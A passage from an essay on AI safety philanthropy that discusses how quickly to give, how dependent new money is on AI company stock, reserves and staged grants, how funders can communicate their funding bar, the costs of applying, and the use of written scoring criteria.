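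The case for funding quickly is strong when a founder has other offers or when an outside decision, such as a vote on a bill, is near. It is weak for an established lab with a year's money in the bank, because the lab can wait another month. Shorter AI timelines strengthen the case for speed, since a project that starts three months late may lose a tenth of the time in which it can matter.

Caution is most valuable where Coefficient has the least experience. It has few older grants above $20 million to learn from, and a typical grant now needs the backing of only two people. With fewer independent judgements, scores are noisier and the chosen grants will fall further short of them. The value of a large grant's last million dollars is also harder to judge than the quality of the team, so a funder can decide quickly whether to support a team and take longer to decide how much money the team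 can use.

In its 2016 essay, Open Philanthropy argued that giving quickly is the fastest way to learn, but it also argued against making large, irrevocable decisions based on unstable views. A funder that decides quickly will learn only if it still writes down its forecasts, which takes minutes.

### Money that depends on AI companies

Much of the case for lowering the bar rests on the prospect of new donors, which depends mostly on the shares of a few companies. The projection of $40 billion a year in giving comes from Smith's (2026) interview with Alexander Berger, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. It assumes that donors will give away 10 percent a year of roughly $370 billion in new charitable assets. Berger added that he had "basically no idea" how large Coefficient itself would become.

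Anthropic went public at $83 a share in November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that its charitable commitments were worth $156 billion early on the first day of trading, when shares were at about $95, and would be worth about $136 billion at $83. These commitments include a company fund, employees' pledged shares and the company's matching gifts, but not the founders' own pledges, which are not legally binding. By 24 November the price had closed at $81.91, according to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*. The commitments were then worth about $135 billion, having lost $21 billion in five days. That loss was more than ten times what AI safety funders expected to give in 2026.

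If donors spend 10 percent of the $136 billion each year and 5 percent of that goes to AI safety, the field would receive $680 million a year. If AI shares then fell by 80 percent, it would receive $136 million. Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Existing donors with large AI holdings would lose money at the same time, so they could not easily make up the difference.

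Cook and Corlouer counted $32.3 billion for the effective altruism community, which tries to do as much good as possible with its money and funded much early AI safety work. More than half of that, $17 billion, was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed less than three weeks after they published.

How much a crash would hurt depends on its cause. If AI shares fell because progress had stalled, dangerous systems would be further away and the field would have more time. If they fell because of high debts or interest rates while the technology kept improving, the field would lose funding just when it needed it. A funder should prepare mainly for the second kind.

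Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes future funding as the product of three uncertain numbers: the value of the assets, the share that donors give away soon, and the share that goes to the cause. If each could be half or double the best guess, the total could be anywhere from an eighth of the estimate to eight times the estimate. Coefficient thinks a much larger sum is as likely as a low or zero one, and prefers to act now and adjust later.

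Even if donors are as likely to give twice the expected money as to give nothing new, the shortfall would probably do more harm than the extra money would do good. Extra money would pay for more grants near the bar, whereas a shortfall would force good organisations to lay off people they had just hired. Coefficient is right that donors who can sell their assets now should spend before donors who can't, but that risk is a reason to spend somewhat less than the average forecast suggests.

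### Reserves, stages and shared costs

In the two-year example, a funder that counts on the new $5 million spends its last dollars this year on grants worth 2.2 units per million. If the money never comes, it has only $2.5 million for next year and has to reject grants worth 7.5 units per million. A funder that thinks the new money has a 50 percent chance of coming keeps $3.7 million for next year.

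A reserve should cover the promises that would be most harmful to break. Suppose a funder pays $100 million a year to groups with permanent staff and fears that a crash could cut its income by 70 percent for a year. It needs a $70 million reserve, held in cash or safe bonds because AI shares would fall along with its income. If a dollar loses 12 percent of its value when spent a year later, as in the example, holding this reserve costs the equivalent of $8.4 million a year, and more if timelines are shorter.

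Staged grants let a funder learn more about a project before committing most of the money. Suppose a $10 million project has a 40 percent chance of doing 20 million units of good and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 8 million units, which is 2 million short of a bar of 1 unit per dollar. If $2 million is enough to find out whether the project will work, the funder can pay that first and pay the other $8 million only if it will. The expected gain above the bar is then 0.4 × (20 − 8) − 2, or 2.8 million units, so the project is worth funding in stages.

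Paying a grant in stages works only if the early results are informative. It also makes hiring harder, because few people leave a secure job for six months of funding. The funder can reduce the hiring problem by setting the conditions for later payments in advance and keeping the money in reserve. It can also pay salaries up front and stage only the computing budget, which is easier to cut.

Funders can also share the cost of a grant so that the grantee does not depend on one donor's wealth, though this protects against a market crash only if the donors' wealth is not all in AI stocks. Open Philanthropy chose not to fill the whole funding gap of every strong group, since doing so might lead other donors to avoid the causes it liked. But sharing can waste staff time. If two funders each spend 40 hours on the same $50,000 grant, the value per dollar needed to justify it rises from 2.6 to 4.2.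 For small grants, one funder should investigate and the others should rely on its work. For large grants, a second investigation adds little to the total cost and may catch a mistake.

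## Telling applicants and donors where the bar is

Once a funder has set its bar, other people need to know roughly where it is. Applicants have to decide whether a proposal is worth writing, and donors have to decide which fund would make the best grants with extra money. Other funders need to know which projects will get funding without them.

For example, a small fund with $1 million might be choosing between two projects. The first is worth 5 units per dollar, but Coefficient Giving would pay for it anyway. The second is worth 2 units per dollar, and Coefficient would turn it down. If Coefficient's marginal grants are worth 1 unit per dollar, funding the first project only frees $1 million of Coefficient's money for more marginal grants. The small fund therefore does twice as much good by choosing the second, but it can't tell this unless it knows roughly where Coefficient's bar is.

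In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote that he kept encountering misconceptions about which AI grants his colleagues would make and why. He said these colleagues regularly recommended right-of-center AI policy work to several funders. A reader then asked whether it was significant that he had not mentioned Good Ventures, the main donor. An applicant's chances may depend on whose money is available as well as on the quality of the work.

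Donors who want independent advice have had trouble too. Both funds that Giving What We Can had relied on for catastrophic risks since 2023 are closing, according to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026). It approached eight possible replacements, but only one, which makes grants on nuclear weapons policy, was available and ready for an evaluation.

### Ways to state the bar

Publishing a number is the simplest way to show where the bar is. NIH institutes used to post a payline, a percentile score up to which they funded nearly every application. If the payline was the 10th percentile, a biologist with a score of 12 could infer that a slightly better version might succeed, and one with a score of 40 could look for another funder. NIH (2025) announced that it would stop using paylines from January 2026. It wants staff to weigh scores together with health priorities, geographic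 balance and career stage, and says that some institutes already worked this way. Virginia Tech's *National Institutes of Health Changes to Funding Paylines* (2025) warned the university's researchers that the change would affect how they interpret their reviews. NIH may make better decisions this way, but applicants can no longer compare their scores with a published cutoff.

A funding threshold helps applicants only if they can tell how their own project would score. The Long-Term Future Fund's 2.9 threshold was on its managers' own scale, so outsiders could learn little from it. The fund therefore also published fictional but typical grants, made by blending details from real applications picked at random at each budget level.

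| Money for six months | One grant the fund would add at this level |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | $40,000 for a vital senior contractor at a leading AI safety group |
| $1 million | $7,500 to help a physics PhD student move into AI safety |
| $5 million | $15,000 to translate a series of blog posts into Spanish |
| $7.5 million | $10,000 for a workshop on project management |
| $10 million | $2,000 for a student to present an alignment paper that the managers don't think is very important |

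A donor who knows how much the fund has raised can use such a list to see what the next dollar would buy. With $1.2 million, the Long-Term Future Fund would have made all the grants in the first two groups and $200,000 worth from the third. The list includes little information about the applicants, though, and their ability strongly affected the real decisions. A reader suggested giving larger grants a higher chance of selection, because a donor's dollar is more likely to go to a large grant than a small one. The fund's grants varied widely in size, with 5 percent at $2,000 or less and 5 percent at $169,000 or more.

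Later the Long-Term Future Fund described nine disguised applications that it had narrowly accepted or rejected, for amounts from $6,000 to $175,000. One was a $25,000 stipend for an expert in international law to finish a book on governing catastrophic risks from AI. A donor who would gladly pay for that book can infer that the fund would use more money well. The fund did not reveal which of the nine it had accepted, so an applicant with a similar book learns only that the decision would be close.

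A reader who complained about this also asked whether a rejected project would pass if it cost 10 to 25 percent less. It might well. If the bar is 1 unit per dollar, a $50,000 project worth 45,000 units fails, at 0.9 units per dollar. If the applicant can cut $10,000 from the budget and lose only 3,000 units, the project rises to 1.05 units per dollar and passes. A funder that tells near misses how close they came gives them a reason to look for such cuts.

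A funder can also set different bars for different topics in a call for research proposals. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to its call for technical AI safety research, lists 21 areas. Stars mark its favourites, and daggers mark topics with a high bar. One starred area is control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would hold if an AI system tried to sabotage its developers. A researcher with one idea in that area and another on a daggered topic can infer which to submit, but not how much better the daggered idea would have to be.

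Open Philanthropy wanted applicants to choose their topics with the guide in mind, whereas the Long-Term Future Fund asked its applicants not to copy the projects at the top of its list. Both policies make sense, because a research call is partly meant to steer experienced researchers, while the success of a stipend for an individual depends heavily on that person's enthusiasm.

Finally, a funder can give reasons for its decisions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund sends applicants anonymous comments from its recommenders. One recommender told the Center for AI Policy that there were more excellent American policy groups than the round could fund, which suggests that the group might have received money in a larger round. EA Funds plans to publish the reasons for a representative selection of its new Transformative AI Fund's grants. It also says that these grants will typically be under $150,000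 and that it doesn't expect to make any above about $1 million, so an institute that needs $3 million can tell that the fund isn't a fit before applying.

Telling applicants why they were rejected may not help them write better proposals. Schweiger and colleagues cite a study in which resubmitted proposals were less likely to win than new ones. That is weak evidence against feedback, since the resubmitted proposals had already been rejected once and were probably weaker to begin with.

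### What applying costs

In public science, applicants bear most of the cost of a grant competition. Schweiger and colleagues report that a proposal takes about 25 to 50 days to write. At success rates of 10 to 25 percent, that comes to 100 to 500 days of work per funded project. An Australian study attributed 85 percent of the total cost to applicants, 10 percent to reviewing and 5 percent to administration.

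Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, asked how much research is lost when scientists compete for grants. In their model, each scientist has a project of a certain value and chooses how much work to put into the proposal. Good projects are easier to write up well, so proposals help the funder find them. Some of the work also sharpens the scientist's ideas, but the rest is wasted.

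The waste is easiest to calculate if reviewers judge perfectly. Suppose the weakest project that wins is worth 50 units. Its author would give up 50 units of other research to win, so every winner has to write a proposal that strong. Under the formula Gross and Bergstrom use as their main example, a scientist whose project is worth 100 units gives up 25 units of other research to write an equally strong proposal.

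| Weakest winning project | Wasted on a 100-unit project | Wasted if winning also brings a personal reward worth 25 units |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 81 | 103.5 |

When money is scarce, the weakest funded project is better, but waste also rises. In the bottom right corner, science loses more from the proposal than it gains from the project. The scientist still applies because the project and the personal reward, such as a promotion, are together worth 125 units to them. Gross and Bergstrom did not fit their numbers to data, so the model shows whether waste rises or falls, but not how large it is.

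In the model, noisy reviewing reduces waste, because the best scientists gain little from polishing a proposal if reviewers can't see the difference. A lottery has a similar effect. If 45 percent of applicants qualify for a draw and 15 percent win, the net gain per grant is the same as in an ordinary competition that funds 45 percent. The average project is worse than in a competition that funds 15 percent, but applicants waste less time on proposals.

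Gross and Bergstrom also conclude that a funder increases waste when it plays down the role of luck. Applicants who think reviewers can rank every proposal precisely will keep polishing theirs. An alignment funder could save them time by admitting that it can't reliably tell borderline applications apart.

Shortening the form may not be enough to save applicants time. When an Australian health research funder halved the length of its applications in 2014, researchers spent more time on them. Gross and Bergstrom think this is because applicants' effort depends on the number and value of the grants, not on the format. This is only one case, but it suggests that an application meant to take an hour will take much longer if applicants believe that polish wins grants.

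AI models may make a good proposal weaker evidence of a good project, since anyone can now produce a polished application with little effort. The Robertson Trust, a Scottish funder, paused new applications in May after demand rose. Its *Relaunching our Large Grants* (2026) also reports more AI-generated applications, lower quality and a falling success rate. A clear bar won't stop people who lose nothing by applying everywhere, but it can help others decide whether to apply.

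### Who applies and who stays away

If a funder describes its bar vaguely, people with no chance will apply, and if it overstates the bar, people who would have won will stay away. If applying takes $2,000 worth of someone's time and a grant would leave them $20,000 better off than their next-best option, they should apply if their chance is above 10 percent. From March 2022 to March 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund approved 263 of 878 applications, or 30 percent. An average applicant facing that choice who had heard that the fund accepted only 5 percent would have wrongly stayed away.

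Publishing examples can also deter people. After reading the fund's invented grants, a software developer commented that funding their own work now seemed like a bad idea and that they might do better to earn money and donate it. The developer may have been right, but they were comparing themselves with one-line descriptions of imaginary people, and modest applicants may be more easily discouraged than confident ones.

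A funder usually loses more by missing a good applicant than by reading a bad application. If the bar is 1 unit of value per dollar and staff time is worth 2,000 units an hour, spending 15 minutes rejecting a hopeless application uses 500 units. Missing a $50,000 grant worth 1.5 units per dollar loses 25,000 units relative to spending the money at the bar, as much as reading 50 hopeless applications. A funder with a short first stage should therefore encourage people who are unsure whether they qualify to apply, as long as it can keep up with the reading.

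The way a funder divides its budget also affects who applies. Adda and Ottaviani (2023), in *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation*, studied funders that give each field money in proportion to its applications:

field's budget = total budget × field's applications / all applications

Suppose a funder divides $10 million between technical and policy work in proportion to the number of applications. With 300 technical applications and 100 policy applications, technical work gets $7.5 million and policy gets $2.5 million. If policy applications double, policy gets $4 million and technical work falls to $6 million, even if the new applications are poor.

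Adda and Ottaviani show that this rule favours fields in which reviewers' judgements are noisy. Noise makes more people think they have a chance, whereas accurate reviewing shrinks a field's budget because weaker researchers know they will lose and don't apply. They tested this on the European Research Council, which extended the rule across all fields after 2014. Funding for the social sciences and humanities then rose by 60 percent, while funding for the life sciences fell by 20 percent. Using reviewers' scores from Norway to measure noise, they found that a field with one standard deviation more noise gained about 0.4 standard deviations in applications and budget share.

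In an extreme case, promising to fund a fixed share of applicants leaves nobody willing to apply. If a funder promises to support 20 percent of applicants, and 100 potential applicants all know exactly how they rank, the bottom 80 won't apply. The funder would then support only four of the remaining 20, so the other 16 won't apply either. By the same reasoning, neither will the last four. A fixed budget for 20 grants avoids this, because the best 20 can apply and win. So a funder with a clear bar should announce how much money it has rather than what share of applicants it intends to fund.

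Alignment funders don't seem to use such a formula, but a funder that spends more on a topic because it receives many applications on it creates a similar incentive. New research agendas, which are hard to judge, could get more money partly because more people think they might get lucky.

### The dispute over written criteria

After several funders turned down the Center for AI Policy, its director argued in 2025 that they should score applications against written criteria published in advance. He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties. In those competitions, a housing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges assessed whatever could not be counted, and everyone could see the final scores.

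He thinks criteria would curb the bias towards research that he sees in grantmakers. Grantmakers can easily call a project promising because they like it, but would find it harder to give it points it clearly hasn't earned. Criteria would also help applicants plan. He says that if he had known what donors expected, he might well have turned down the job of building up the center, which would have saved them about $2 million.

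Public funders routinely use formalised criteria, so it is hard to defend a Long-Term Future Fund manager's claim that no functional fund had them. His better argument was that the fund deliberately included people with different principles, so it had no single list to publish. A fund can keep that variety if each grantmaker publishes their own criteria, as the director also suggests. The manager's principles were scattered across many forum comments, and he admitted that collecting them would be a pain. Applicants would find it even harder, because they don't know who will read their proposal.

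The director says funders can score the quality of meetings as well as the number, in reply to the objection that lobbyists would hold pointless meetings to raise their count. He compares criteria to a restaurant inspection, which is hard to pass without cleaning the kitchen.

The comparison works when meeting the criterion improves the work. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call includes research on "unlearning" (removing dangerous knowledge from an AI model). To qualify, researchers must test whether an attacker with full access to the model's inner workings can recover the knowledge. Someone who adds this test only to win the grant still makes the research better, unlike a lobbyist who adds 100 useless meetings.

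Measurable criteria can mislead even when nobody games them, as the MATS coding test did. Adding up scores is also misleading when a grant's value is a product, such as a law's value times the change in its chance of passing. If one group scores 9 for influence and 1 for the value of its bill, and another scores 5 for each, both get 10 points. Multiplying the scores gives 9 for the first group and 25 for the second.

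The director would let funders overrule a score if they wrote down why. This seems right, and the success of the NIH's few hand-picked exceptions offers some support. A funder should count its exceptions and later compare them with the projects it would have funded on points alone. If it overrules a third of its scores, it probably needs new criteria.

An alignment funder could publish its minimum requirements and the main questions its investigators ask, but keep the exact points private. Applicants would learn enough to decide whether to apply, and the scoring would be harder to game. Staff would still have to use the points to explain their choices to one another. Outsiders could check a sample of decisions, though not every one.

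### A yearly account of the bar

A funder can tell everyone roughly where its bar is by counting its decisions and giving the main reason for each. An invented fund with 400 applications might publish this:

| Decision | Applications | What a reader could do |
|---|---|---|
| Funded | 80 | Look for similar projects |
| Narrowly below the bar | 30, asking for $1.8 million | Offer the fund more money, or support some of them directly |
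| Clearly below the bar | 200 | Change the plan before applying again |
| Outside the fund's scope | 50 | Apply elsewhere |
| Not examined for lack of staff time | 35 | Apply again or elsewhere without changing the plan |
| Legal or reputational obstacles | 5 | Look for a funder without these limits |

The second row shows a donor what extra money would fund. A $1 million gift would pay for about half of the near misses. A $10 million gift would pay for all of them, but the fund would then have to lower its bar a long way or find new projects to spend the rest.

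Funds should list rejections for lack of staff time in a separate row because they aren't based on the proposal's quality. If a fund sends every rejected applicant the same letter, those whose proposals nobody examined may conclude that their ideas were bad and drop them.

Legal obstacles can also matter. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing lead writes that many of the grants he found most exciting were also the most legally risky for the fund's host organisation. Some would have gone to for-profit companies or to work close to policy, and over time he adjusted what he was willing to consider. Another funder might have taken those projects if it had known about them. When the fund closed, it sent almost all its applications to Lightcone Commons where applicants had agreed to this. An open fund could do the same every year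 with the applications it narrowly rejects.

The funder should also report how far its bar has moved and whether the cause was more money, better applications or a new view of how soon powerful AI will arrive. To measure the change, it could mix ten of last year's borderline applications in with the new ones and have reviewers score them all without knowing which are which. If the old ones now score well above the funding line, the bar has fallen. Scores are so noisy that ten cases would reveal only a large change, but the funder could add more to detect smaller ones.

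All this would take about 45 hours a year, or $4,500 at $100 an hour: five hours to record the reasons, 30 for three people to score the old applications, and ten to write it up. A fund that is raising money has a reason to make its near misses sound impressive, so it should let an outsider read a few of the original applications.

EA Funds has promised to publish the Transformative AI Fund's first quarterly report before the end of 2026, and it asks people to judge the fund by these reports. It plans to break down the fund's grants by size and cause. If it also described the applications the fund narrowly rejected, donors could see what additional donations would fund.
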